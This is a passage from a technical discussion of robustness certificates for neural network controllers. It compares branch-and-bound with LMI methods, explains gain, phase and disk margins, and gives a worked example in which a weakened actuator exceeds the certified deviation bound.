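For a known plant with few states and no dynamic uncertainty, these advantages rarely justify certifying a region one-fiftieth as large. The two approaches can also be used together. Branch and bound can compute rigorous limits on Λ and on the training error, which the published Keep-Close studies lack, and the LMI can combine those limits with the unknown dynamics. This would not remove the looseness that comes from letting the gain vary freely.

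Aviation authorities commonly measure robustness by gain and phase margins, which are the amounts by which the strength or timing of the feedback can change before the loop becomes unstable. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, note that US Federal Aviation Administration regulations include these margins. A loop can have large margins for each change separately and still become unstable after a tiny change in both, so they train networks to meet a disk margin, which allows both changes at once. A symmetric disk margin of 2/3, for example, guarantees stability if the gain halves or doubles, or if the phase shifts by up to 37 degrees. Keep-Close's γ covers only the changes included in its uncertainty set, and the certificate in the running example assumed an actuator at full strength. If the actuator loses half its strength, the loop remains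 stable for small commands, but a command of 0.2 makes it settle at 0.321. That deviation is 61 per cent of the reference state, more than four times the certified 14.1 per cent. An engineer who needs both guarantees has to include the gain and phase changes in the uncertainty set and compute γ again.
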